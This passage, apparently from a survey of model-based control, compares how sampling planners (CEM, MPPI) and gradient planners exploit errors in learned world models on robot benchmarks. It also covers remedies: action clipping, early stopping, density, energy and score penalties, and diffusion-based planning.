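The fraction is the weighted average displacement of the samples from the mean. With very many samples, this is exactly how far MPPI moves the mean. If $\mu'$ is the new mean, then

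$$\mu' = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\nabla F(\mu)$$

When $\lambda$ is large compared with the differences in cost between samples, $F$ is close to the average predicted cost over a cloud of plans around $\mu$. Averaging flattens narrow features. If the model's error along one coordinate $x$ is a wave $A\sin(kx)$, averaging over normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies its height and slope by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. Each of the three errors below has a maximum slope of 1, so gradient descent responds to them equally strongly. The last column shows the maximum slope after averaging with $\sigma = 0.1$.

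| Error in predicted cost | Length of one wave | Slope without averaging | Slope after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01\sin(100x)$ | 0.06 | 1 | practically 0 |
| $0.1\sin(10x)$ | 0.63 | 1 | 0.61 |
| $\sin(x)$ | 6.3 | 1 | 0.995 |

A sampling planner is therefore well protected against jagged errors but has little protection against broad ones. The two-step example with the misjudged step length had a broad error, because the model predicted half of the real movement for every action. In that example, averaging over samples adds a constant to the predicted cost without moving its minimum, so MPPI would also end up 10 units past the goal.

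The protection is weaker when $\lambda$ is small, because the weights concentrate on the few samples with the lowest predicted cost. If a sample lands in a deep, narrow dip in that cost, it can pull the mean towards the dip.

For CEM, the same derivation works with the exponential weight replaced by 1 for the plans it keeps and 0 for the rest. If $\gamma$ is the predicted cost of the worst plan kept, and one treats it as fixed, the mean moves by

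$$\mu' = \mu + \sigma^2\,\nabla_\mu \log \Pr\big[\hat c(a)\le\gamma\big]$$

CEM moves towards regions where a sampled plan is likely to score well, and this probability is also an average over the noise. But CEM refits its spread $\sigma$, which shrinks as the search converges and so reduces the smoothing. At a spread of 0.05, the slope in the middle row of the table recovers from 0.61 to 0.88. Model errors too narrow to affect the search early on can therefore affect it towards the end.

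### How fast CEM accumulates error

The example with 100 coordinates and a flat true cost shows how much sampling slows the search for errors. If CEM samples with a spread of 0.1, the predicted costs of its plans have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as for the random moves in that example. The lowest tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so keeping the best 30 of 300 plans lowers the predicted cost by about 0.09, and all of that is error. A gradient planner can lower the predicted cost by 0.5 in one update by moving every coordinate by 0.1 against its slope.

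Selection also narrows the distribution. Along the direction in which the error falls fastest, the kept plans have only 17% of the original variance. But that direction is spread evenly over 100 coordinates, so the variance of each coordinate falls by just 0.8%. CEM with a separate variance per coordinate therefore keeps searching at almost full spread. After 30 iterations, its gain from error is about 2.5, and it has moved each coordinate by about 0.5, five times the starting spread. A planner that kept a full covariance matrix would shrink its samples along that direction and stall at a gain of about 0.15, but the matrix has 5,050 separate entries, far too many to estimate from 30 plans.

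| Search | Rollouts | Predicted cost lowered by error |
|---|---|---|
| One CEM iteration | 300 | 0.09 |
| Best of 9,000 plans from the starting distribution | 9,000 | 0.19 |
| 30 CEM iterations | 9,000 | 2.5 |
| 5 gradient updates, each moving every coordinate by 0.1 | 5, each with a backward pass | 2.5 |

The CEM figures assume very large samples. A real run gains somewhat less because it has to estimate the spread from 30 plans. MPPI behaves similarly. With a temperature of 0.05 and a fixed spread, it gains 0.05 per iteration, or 1.5 over 30 iterations.

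Drawing all 9,000 rollouts from one distribution does little harm, but starting each batch where the last one ended does a lot. Jia and colleagues prove a general bound for the first case. Suppose a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost from $N$ plans fixed in advance, and the model's errors have mean zero and tails no heavier than a normal distribution with scale $s$. On average, the true cost of the chosen plan then exceeds that of the best one by at most $2s\sqrt{2\log N}$. Raising $N$ from 9,000 to 36,000 increases this bound by only 7%. They note that the result is a prediction for CEM, not a guarantee, because CEM adapts its samples.

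### Gradient descent and CEM on PointMaze

The claim that CEM resists model error rests largely on the PointMaze measurement by Agrawal and colleagues, in which the gap between model and simulator grew under gradient descent but not under CEM. For their planning experiments, they list plans of five model steps, with 100 Adam updates for gradient descent and the usual 30 iterations of 300 plans for CEM.

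This fits the smoothing argument if the model's errors on PointMaze are mostly narrow, but CEM may also have covered less distance in its 30 iterations, and the measurement can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show how CEM behaves on other tasks. When Agrawal and colleagues let both planners replan, gradient descent had a lower success rate than CEM on PointMaze (68% against 92%), Push-T (76% against 92%) and Reacher (42% against 66%), but the two were nearly level on Wall, at 80% and 82%. Success rates with replanning are only loosely related to the gap, so the Wall result is weak evidence about which planner exploits the model more there.

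Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tested a gradient planner on a harder task, AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Their world model plans at three time scales, and the upper levels set subgoals for the lowest one. At each of 720 saved moments, they stopped the planner after different numbers of updates, executed the next few steps of each plan from the same simulator state, and measured how far the robot ended from the current subgoal in feature space. This true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 updates, then barely changed, at 22.8 after 30 updates and 23.4 after 90. The gap between true and predicted error rose from 8.6 to 16.7 over the 90 updates.

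The long search also left the model unable to identify the best of the resulting plans. At each of 300 states, Liu and colleagues ran eight separate gradient searches and executed the winner of each. The model picked the best of the eight 12% of the time, which is chance level. It could still distinguish good plans from bad ones when no optimizer had searched for its weak points, and it picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time.

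### Executing the plan after every iteration

In a similar test of sampling planners, Tian and colleagues ran CEM on DINO-WM for 148 Wall problems and executed the current mean plan after every iteration. Success rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60. The median predicted cost fell throughout, while the median true cost reached its minimum at iteration 11 and then rose. With LeWM, success fell much less between the best iteration and the last, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom. On all three tasks, the search cut the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

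They turned this into a test for any planner and measured the adversarial rate of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Each entry gives the rate and, in brackets, how many problems the final plan failed out of those solved at some iteration. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Task | World model | Adversarial rate of CEM | Adversarial rate of MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
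| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Push-T | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

Agrawal and colleagues found CEM robust on PointMaze, which is at the bottom of the table. Their finding is compatible with the table, but it can't support a general claim that CEM resists model error. With models from the same DINO-WM family, CEM lost no solved problems on PointMaze but more than half of them on Wall. MPPI was no safer than CEM. In the four cases that allow a direct comparison, MPPI lost solved problems at a clearly higher rate on Wall with both models and at practically the same rate on Cube and TwoRoom.

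A plan near the edge of the success criterion can pass at one iteration and miss at the last even if the planner exploited nothing, so the rates of 6% to 8% may contain little exploitation. On Wall, however, the median true cost rose, which is more than variation around a threshold. The result of 0 of 50 is compatible with a real rate of up to about 6%. The test executes only plans from CEM and MPPI, so it doesn't show how gradient descent would have done on Wall.

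### Clipping, longer searches and replanning

An obvious remedy is to keep the planner's actions within the range of the training data. Tian and colleagues clipped every sampled action to that range and repeated the test with CEM:

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the final plan | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Success with clipping | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Adversarial rate | 52% | 16% | 7% |
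| Adversarial rate with clipping | 37% | 16% | 1% |

Clipping helped on Wall but did not restore success to its peak of 56%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been out of range, and clipping did not change the adversarial rate. The plans that failed there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted, and limiting individual actions cannot rule out such a sequence. On TwoRoom, clipping reduced the adversarial rate to nearly zero, but success fell by 7 points. The planner gave up fewer solutions because it had found fewer, so the adversarial rate should not be used alone.

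A bigger search did not help either. With three times as many plans per iteration, success was 45% on Wall, 59% on Cube and 76% on TwoRoom, none of them a significant change. With twice as many iterations, it was 28%, 64% and 75%. On Wall, at least, the extra iterations hurt, as they did in the 100-coordinate example. Stopping early was more useful. When Tian and colleagues chose the number of iterations on a separate set of problems, CEM reached 56% on Wall, 68% on Cube and 77% on TwoRoom. But choosing when to stop requires executing plans on problems like the ones the agent will face. The predicted cost within a single search can't be used to decide, because it keeps falling.

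Most published evaluations let the agent replan, which almost entirely hides the problem. Under the released protocols with replanning, CEM solved 88% of the Wall problems, 70% on Cube and 85% on TwoRoom. The score on Wall rose so much partly because the protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans begin to degrade, and the first plan already solves 54%. The agent then makes a second plan from wherever the first one left it, which brings the total to 88%. A good score with replanning therefore doesn't show that the model and the planner work well together over a full search. Absolute scores on Wall also differ between papers, as Zhou and colleagues reported 74% for a single CEM plan, which is higher than at any iteration in the experiment by Tian and colleagues.

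### The mislabelled positions on Wall

Performance declines on Wall because the released recordings contain wrongly scaled positions, from which DINO-WM learned to underestimate by half how far an action moves the position. Smoothing by averaging over samples doesn't reduce this error, because it has the same direction for every action in every place. The error leads the planner to choose oversized actions, and clipping helps only by cutting off the largest of them.

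Further training on corrected positions taken from the simulator raised CEM's success from 39% to 82%. When Tian and colleagues used positions read from the images instead, success reached 85%, with an adversarial rate of 3%. This method is useful in practice because it needs only the recordings, not a simulator. Without changing the labels, they also raised success to 76% by checking each plan against its own predicted states.

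The two highest of the thirteen rates, 68% and 52%, both come from a model trained on faulty labels, and a team that had found the fault would have fixed it. Without those two rates, the strongest evidence against CEM is the 47% rate for LeWM on Reacher, and no one has traced that failure to a comparable mistake in the data. Still, the fault was in a public release, and a planner with a full search exposed it. Models trained on real robot logs are likely to contain similarly broad errors, because clocks drift and sensors are miscalibrated.

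### Success rates side by side

Several groups have compared the planners by success alone. Terver and colleagues tested CEM, plain gradient descent, Adam and NeverGrad on a range of JEPA-style world models. NeverGrad is a library of derivative-free optimizers that chooses its own method by default. They recommend CEM with squared distance as the cost function, both for simulated navigation and for manipulation with real robot data. They tuned the number of samples and iterations jointly for CEM and NeverGrad but left NeverGrad's own parameters at their defaults. Their comparison does not show whether the gradient planners did worse because they exploited the model or because they got stuck.

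Jia and colleagues ran the same kinds of planners on 96 Push-T episodes with each of two models, executing one plan per episode. CEM solved 130 of the 192 cases. Their paired comparisons imply that NeverGrad solved 86, gradient descent 18 and MPPI 3. MPPI's failure probably reflects its settings more than the method, since no settings for Push-T had been released and they used defaults. With other settings and another model, Tian and colleagues found that MPPI beat CEM on TwoRoom, 86% to 77%. On Wall, CEM beat MPPI, 39% to 24% with DINO-WM and 71% to 56% with JEPA-WM. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) compares the planners at one library's default settings. The best sampling planner was iCEM on TwoRoom and Cube and CEM on Push-T and Reacher. The ranking among sampling planners evidently depends on the task and on tuning, and the differences vary too much to attribute to the update rule.

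These planners also share a weakness that smoothing doesn't fix. They draw their first samples from a normal distribution that isn't based on how the recorded agent behaved. Couso Coddou and colleagues illustrate this with the four-legged robot in AntMaze, which has eight joints. A normal distribution sends each joint an independent random command at every step, so the robot twitches, whereas in the recordings it walks. From the first iteration, the model has to predict the outcomes of movements it has never seen. In their experiments, CEM reached 87% of goals 20 steps away and 42% of goals 80 steps away, averaged over three world models and four simpler tasks. On AntMaze, it reached 0.4% of goals two maze cells away. They attribute part of this failure to the mismatch between sampled and recorded actions, and searching over learned movement patterns instead of raw actions raised the AntMaze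 figure to 38%. A sampling planner therefore stays near the training data only if the recorded behaviour roughly resembles independent noise, a condition that a ball in a maze comes closer to meeting than a walking robot does.

### Search failures and scoring failures

Jia and colleagues devised a way to tell search failures from failures in which the model prefers a bad plan to a good one, for problems where they already knew a solution. They cut a 30-step window out of a demonstration, replayed its actions from the starting state, and used the last image as the goal. The demonstrated actions $\bar a$ are then a solution by construction. When CEM failed on such a problem, they scored the known solution with the planner's own predicted cost and compared it with the set $\mathcal{C}$ of plans that CEM had evaluated:

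$$\text{search failure:}\quad \hat c(\bar a) < \min_{a\in\mathcal{C}} \hat c(a), \qquad\qquad \text{scoring failure:}\quad \hat c(\bar a) \ge \min_{a\in\mathcal{C}} \hat c(a)$$

A failure is a search failure if the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had found that solution, and a scoring failure otherwise.

They applied the test in four simulated environments. Metaworld is a benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, and RoboCasa simulates a kitchen. V-JEPA-2-AC is a world model trained on recordings of real robots. They had no demonstrations for the goals on Wall, so they wrote a script that moves the agent through the door.

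| Environment | World model | CEM failures | Search failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

The split between environments is nearly complete. A second experiment supports the label on Push-T. On 64 other problems, Jia and colleagues executed 900 of the 9,000 plans that CEM had sampled for each. CEM failed 20 of these problems, and choosing the best executed plan would have solved only 3 of them, which suggests that good plans were missing from the samples for the other 17.

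On Metaworld, the failures came from model exploitation. The known solution has a true cost of 0, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for it and only about 0.32 for the plans CEM chose. In every failure, the true cost of the chosen plan was higher than the predicted cost, by a median factor of 2.3. The errors came from the model's predictions, not the feature distance. When computed on the image the simulator actually reached, the feature distance gave a successful plan a lower cost than a failed one in 94% of random pairs. When computed on the model's prediction, it did so in 54%, barely better than chance.

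If this diagnosis is right, a larger search should help on Push-T but not on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues recorded this prediction before running CEM with four times as many plans per iteration. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems with each model, but the size of the improvement was unrelated to the change in true cost (rank correlations of −0.10 for DINO-WM and −0.02 for JEPA-WM). On Push-T, the correlations were 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM. Successes on Push-T rose from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, they fell from 45 to 43 of 112 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, which could be chance. The evidence for the prediction is clear with DINO-WM but only suggestive with JEPA-WM.

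The Wall row seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that CEM gave up good plans on Wall because the model rated bad ones better. The two groups may have used different trained models, which could explain part of the difference. CEM solved 39 of 64 problems (about 61%) for Jia and colleagues, against 39% for Tian and colleagues. But both labels, search failure and adversarial plan, can also fit the same problem. Suppose CEM ends with a plan that the model rates at 0.05, where lower is better, but that actually leaves the agent behind the wall. An earlier, successful plan was rated at 0.10, and a scripted path that ends exactly on the goal would have been rated at 0.02. Tian and colleagues would count the final plan as adversarial because the planner gave up a working plan for it. Jia and colleagues would count a search failure because the scripted path would have been rated better.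 So a search failure doesn't imply that the model rated the executed plan correctly, or that more searching will help. On Wall, with the released DINO-WM, doubling the iterations made the results worse.

The main kind of failure can change even when the environment stays the same. Jia and colleagues kept Push-T and the planner unchanged and rounded the predictor's weights to fewer bits. On a set of 32 problems, scoring failures made up 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. For JEPA-WM, the share did not pass half until 4 bits. Moving the goal from 30 to 60 steps ahead raised DINO-WM's scoring failures from 3 of 20 failures to 13 of 25, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures. A planner that is safe with one model at one distance can therefore start exploiting errors when someone compresses the model to run on a robot or sets a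 more distant goal.

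## Penalties for plans that leave the training data

Clipping the actions cannot catch a plan that strings ordinary actions into an unusual sequence. A broader remedy measures how unfamiliar the whole plan is, including the states that the model predicts along the way, and adds this to the quantity the planner minimizes:

$$J(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\, u(a)$$

The function $u$ is large for plans whose rollouts look unlike the recorded data. The weight $\beta$ sets how much increase in predicted cost a one-unit decrease in $u$ can offset. Gradient planners and sampling planners can both minimize $J$ in place of $\hat c$. The methods differ mainly in how they compute $u$.

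### How a penalty changes the choice of plan

In the corridor example, plan A went straight at the wall in steps longer than any in the recordings, and plan B used the side door. In a third plan, C, the agent stays where it is, as it often did in the recordings, and the predicted cost is 100. Let $u$ be the squared distance from a plan's actions to the nearest recorded ones, and suppose it is 4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C.

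| Weight $\beta$ | $J$ of A (into the wall) | $J$ of B (through the door) | $J$ of C (stay put) | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 100 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 100 | A |
| 1 | 4.01 | 1.10 | 100 | B |
| 1,000 | 4,000.01 | 101 | 100 | C |

Any weight between about 0.25 and 990 gives the right answer here. A real planner can choose among plans with any degree of unfamiliarity, so the usable range is narrower.

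The penalty also changes the bound on how much damage the model's errors can do. Without it, the bound depended on the worst error over all plans that the search can reach. Suppose the penalty is always at least as large as the amount by which the model underestimates a plan's cost, so $-e(a) \le \beta u(a)$ for every plan $a$. Then $J(a)$ is never below the true cost. If $a^*$ is the plan with the lowest $J$ and $a^\circ$ the plan with the lowest true cost,

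$$c(a^*) \le J(a^*) \le J(a^\circ) = c(a^\circ) + e(a^\circ) + \beta u(a^\circ)$$

The chosen plan is therefore worse than the best one by at most $e(a^\circ) + \beta u(a^\circ)$. This bound depends only on the best plan, so errors on other plans no longer matter. Both terms are small if the recordings cover the best plan well. If they don't, the bound is loose and the penalty may steer the agent away from that plan. The weak point is the assumption that the penalty outweighs the model's optimism everywhere, which nobody can check from the recordings alone.

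### The denoising autoencoder

Boney and colleagues, whose reactor plan stayed close to the plant's real behaviour only with such a penalty, define unfamiliarity through probability. They take $u$ to be the negative logarithm of the density $p$ of the recorded data, evaluated along the rollout. The density of an entire trajectory is hard to learn, so they add up the densities of short windows:

$$J(a) = \hat c(a) - \beta \sum_\tau \log p(x_\tau), \qquad x_\tau = (o_\tau, a_\tau, \dots, o_{\tau+w}, a_{\tau+w})$$

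Here $o_\tau$ is the predicted observation at step $\tau$. For the reactor, a window held five successive pairs of measurements and valve settings.

A gradient planner doesn't need $\log p$ itself, only its gradient, which statisticians call the score. Boney and colleagues obtain it from a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a recorded window with random noise added and learns to output the clean original. Let $x$ be the clean window and $\tilde x$ the same window after adding normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate. The noisy windows have the density

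$$p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde x;\, x, \sigma^2 I)\, dx$$

Only the normal density depends on $\tilde x$, and its derivative is the density times $(x-\tilde x)/\sigma^2$. Dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde x)$ turns the integral into an average over the clean windows that could have produced $\tilde x$:

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{p_\sigma(\tilde x)}\int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde x;\, x, \sigma^2 I)\, \frac{x-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}\, dx = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] - \tilde x}{\sigma^2}$$

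A network $g$ that minimizes squared error does best by outputting exactly this average, so $g(\tilde x) = \mathbb{E}[x\mid\tilde x]$ and

$$g(\tilde x) - \tilde x = \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x)$$

The denoised input minus the input therefore points towards regions where the recorded data are denser. Strictly, this difference is the score of the data blurred by the noise.

For each window $x_\tau$, the planner adds $\beta\,(x_\tau - g(x_\tau))$, with $\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\beta$, to the cost's gradient with respect to that window, then backpropagates to the actions. The action components of this term reach the actions directly, but the predicted-state components pass through the world model's Jacobians, so errors in those Jacobians distort the penalty's gradient too.

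### Results on Half-cheetah

To test the penalty, Boney and colleagues used PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua and colleagues published in 2018. PETS trains several networks on the same data and rolls out sampled trajectories through them, which already gives some protection against model error. Boney and colleagues trained three PETS models for 300 episodes each on Half-cheetah, a simulated runner, and tested each for five episodes with replanning. The figures are average returns (total reward per episode), so higher is better.

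| Planner | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 ± 2,865 | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, Adam's actions drove the simulator into unstable states. With it, Adam went from complete failure to outperforming plain CEM, which is strong evidence that the penalty prevents such failures in a gradient planner. CEM's gain of about 18% is less certain. The difference is about 1.8 standard errors if the spreads are standard deviations over the 15 episodes, and those episodes come from only three trained models.

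Boney and colleagues then let the agent learn from scratch, using a single network instead of the ensemble and retraining the network after every episode on all the data collected so far. The agent learned to run within a couple of episodes, much faster than PETS. Some of this gain came from training the network longer, for at least 100 passes over the data after each episode compared with five in PETS. With that extra training and no penalty, a single network did almost as well as PETS, and adding the penalty improved performance further.

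The agent stopped improving after about ten episodes and never reached the performance that PETS reaches after 300. Boney and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. An agent that avoids unfamiliar states collects no data about them, so they stay unfamiliar. In a preliminary test, adding random noise to the optimized actions considerably improved later performance, which supports this explanation.

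### Whether the planner can exploit the autoencoder

A neural network that computes the penalty will have weaknesses of its own, which the planner may exploit. Boney and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a denoising autoencoder is safe because, unlike most density models, it explicitly learns the gradient of the log density.

That answer fits a planner that follows $x - g(x)$ directly. In software this means adding $\|g(x)-x\|^2$ to the cost and treating the output of $g$ as a constant during backpropagation. But Boney and colleagues found no benefit from holding $g$ constant, and in their experiments they minimized the plain squared residual, which behaves differently. By the formula above,

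$$\|g(x)-x\|^2 = \sigma^4\, \|\nabla \log p_\sigma(x)\|^2$$

This is zero wherever the density is stationary, including at its peaks, where the data are, but also at the lowest point of a valley between two peaks.

Suppose a pillar stands in the agent's way. The agent steered left (action −1) in half of the recordings and right (action +1) in the other half. Action 0 leads into the pillar. With noise of $\sigma = 0.3$, the best possible denoiser is $g(x) = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$.

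| Action | Density relative to a recorded action | Negative log density, relative to a recorded action | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 4.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.0 | 0.008 | 4.86 | 0.00 |

The squared residual is as low for steering into the pillar as for the recorded actions, although the density there is about 130 times lower. From a starting value of 0.1, a planner that follows the score ends at 1, while one that minimizes the squared residual ends at 0, the midpoint, which steers into the pillar. Every search that minimizes the squared residual from within 0.17 of the midpoint also ends there. CEM cannot follow a gradient, so in this method it can use only the squared residual.

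This example assumes a perfect denoiser. A real one is trained only on inputs within a few noise widths of the recordings. Farther out, nothing in the training makes $g(x) - x$ point back towards the data, so a planner that holds $g$ constant isn't safe there either.

The squared residual worked in practice on Half-cheetah. Plots from the fifth training episode show the penalty rising and falling with the model's errors. The residual is zero only where every component of the score is zero, and with Half-cheetah's 25 state and action variables, such points may be too rare to matter. The evidence suggests that the penalty is useful, but it doesn't establish that a planner cannot exploit it.

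Boney and colleagues also tried a cruder density model, a normal distribution with a separate variance for each variable, fitted to the recorded states and actions. It helped in the first few episodes but then consistently led the search to a bad local minimum. The pillar example shows how this can happen, because a normal distribution fitted to the actions −1 and +1 peaks at 0.

### An energy for planners that need a number

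Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, concede that the denoising error is not an accurate penalty for planners without gradients, and they replace it. Their network outputs one number for each transition $x = (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the energy $E(x)$, which defines a density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for every plan, so the planner can leave it out and use $u(a) = \sum_t E(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.

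They train the energy on the same denoising task. Since the score is $-\nabla E$, the best denoised version of a noisy transition $\tilde x$ is $\tilde x - \sigma^2 \nabla E(\tilde x)$, and the training minimizes its distance from the clean one:

$$\min_E\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| x - \tilde x + \sigma^2\, \nabla E(\tilde x) \big\|^2$$

Training needs two backward passes per step, one to compute $\nabla E$ and another to update the weights. For the pillar, a well-trained energy would be 4.86 higher at action 0 than at the recorded actions, so CEM would avoid action 0.

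On Half-cheetah with pre-trained PETS models, CEM reached a return of 13,052 ± 2,814 with the energy penalty and 12,967 with the squared residual, a difference of less than 1% and far too small to count. Neither penalty improved results on Cartpole or the two robot-arm tasks. The energy penalty looked better with a poorer Half-cheetah model, trained on only five episodes, though this comparison covers a single point in a single run. There, CEM without a penalty found plans with high predicted but low real returns. The squared residual reduced this gap, and the energy penalty almost closed it and led to better real outcomes.

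An agent that learned from scratch with the energy penalty ran well on Half-cheetah after 20,000 steps, about 17 minutes of simulated experience. Ant, a four-legged robot, walked reasonably well after 4,000 steps. As with the autoencoder, PETS overtook the agent on Half-cheetah later in training, and Boney, Kannala and Ilin again suspect that the agent explored too little.

### Following the score without a number

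Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* that a gradient planner should learn the score (the gradient of the data's log density) directly instead of estimating the density, because a density model, like a world model, can have small errors in its values and large errors in its slope.

They arrive at the score from distance. For recorded state-action pairs $x_i$, they define a smoothed squared distance to the data:

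$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_i \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big) + C$$

The constant $C$ keeps the expression positive. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the expression tends to half the squared distance to the nearest recorded pair, up to that constant. It also equals $-\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(x)$ up to another constant, so its gradient is the denoiser residual $x - g(x)$. Penalizing low density is therefore the same as penalizing distance from the data.

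One reason to expect the penalty to cover the model's errors is that distance to the recorded data can limit them. If the model's one-step error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error at any input is at most the error at the nearest recorded input plus $L$ times the distance to it. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating $L$ by comparing errors between pairs of recorded inputs. This estimate works only for directions in which the recordings vary, and a planner can do the most harm in the other directions.

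Suh and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on the distance ends on recorded data. At any stationary point, $x$ equals a weighted average of the recorded inputs, with weights that fall off with distance. As $\sigma$ shrinks, all the weight goes to the nearest input. If several are equally near, $x$ sits at their midpoint. Those midpoints are maxima or saddle points of the distance, so descent from a random start almost never stops there. For the pillar, gradient descent on the distance moves away from action 0, where the squared residual has a minimum. But the proof assumes the exact distance and no goal cost. Computing the exact distance means comparing every input with the entire dataset, so they train a network $s(x,\sigma)$ to approximate the score, and the proof doesn't cover this approximation.

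The planner runs Adam on the actions and adds the learned score to the gradient of the predicted cost. It lowers the noise level during the search because large noise gives a useful direction far from the data, while small noise gives precision near it.

In a small simulated example, an agent moves freely in a plane except inside a circular pit, where its actions have no effect. No recording enters the pit. The planner sends the agent straight into the pit if the penalty's weight is too small, and the agent makes no progress towards its goal if the weight is too large. Weights between 0.01 and 1 worked. If the noise level is too low, the learned score is wrong except right next to the data. If it is too high, the score points to the average of all the data, which in this example is in the pit.

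The best-known alternative to these penalties is ensemble disagreement, which trains several models on the same data from different starting weights and uses the spread of their predictions as $u$. In the pit example, all the models learned the same simple rule of motion and extrapolated it across the pit, so the spread stayed small and the planner sent the agent into it.

The most demanding test has a very large number of coordinates. A dot moves in a plane, and the planner sees it as an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The action is also an image of that size, and its brightness pattern determines the movement. A plan of 15 steps thus has 15,360 coordinates. Suh and colleagues compared the predicted cost of each planner's result with the cost on execution:

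| Planner | Predicted cost | Cost when executed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | 0.80 | 1,862 |
| Adam, learned score | 87.6 | 124.7 |
| Adam, ensemble disagreement | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| CEM, ensemble disagreement | 2,245 | 2,902 |

Without a penalty, the predicted cost is over 2,000 times too low, because the planner produced unrealistic images that happened to score well. With the learned score as a penalty, the plan's predicted cost is a hundred times higher than without one, but its true cost is fifteen times lower. The two planners that penalize ensemble disagreement failed to find a plan that was good even by their own objective, which is unsurprising for CEM given the number of coordinates it had to search.

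The method also worked on a real robot pushing a box, using only 750 recorded transitions as data. The state consisted of the positions of motion-capture markers on the box, which stay a fixed distance apart. In rollouts without the penalty, the predicted markers drifted apart, which is physically impossible. The score corrected their spacing, and the average final cost over five trials fell from 51.2 to 8.9, from 35.9 to 7.7 and from 61.4 to 9.1 for the three goals.

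On a standard benchmark of recorded locomotion data, Suh and colleagues' planner outscored both a method that penalizes ensemble disagreement and plain imitation of the recordings, each on seven of nine datasets. But on the medium-quality walking dataset it scored 36.2 while imitation scored 75.3, so a planner that stays near the data can still do much worse than imitating it.

### Generating the plan from the prior

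All these methods keep the world model and add a second network to restrain the planner. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, drop the world model. Their system, Diffuser, learns a density over whole trajectories $\tau$, each an array with one column of state and action per time step. To plan, it samples from that density after tilting it towards low cost:

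$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{-c(\tau)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log \tilde p(\tau) = c(\tau) - \log p(\tau) + \text{const}$$

The right-hand side is again a cost plus unfamiliarity, but the planner now generates states and actions together instead of computing the states from the actions. The density replaces the model because it assigns low probability to a trajectory whose next state doesn't follow from its action.

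Diffuser is a diffusion model, which turns noise into data through many small denoising steps. Planning goes as follows:

1. Fill the array with random noise.
2. Denoise it slightly, and shift the result a little in the direction that lowers the cost.
3. Overwrite the first state with the one the agent observes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, execute the first action, and plan again.

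If the task is to reach a goal state, Diffuser can skip the cost and overwrite the last state with the goal as well. Denoising then fills in the path between the first state and the goal, as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. Because Diffuser no longer searches for the lowest predicted cost, it no longer selects for favourable errors. It can still generate a path that the agent cannot follow, and it has no separate world model to check the path against.

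In mazes of three sizes, where the agent earns a reward only at the goal, Diffuser scored 114, 122 and 123 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. MPPI scored 33, 10 and 5. It planned with the true dynamics, so it had no model errors to exploit. It failed because its search failed, and the comparison isn't evidence about adversarial plans. On the locomotion benchmark, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about the same as the best methods that don't plan and higher than most that plan with a learned model. Suh and colleagues list its scores beside their own for six of these datasets, and Diffuser scores higher on four.

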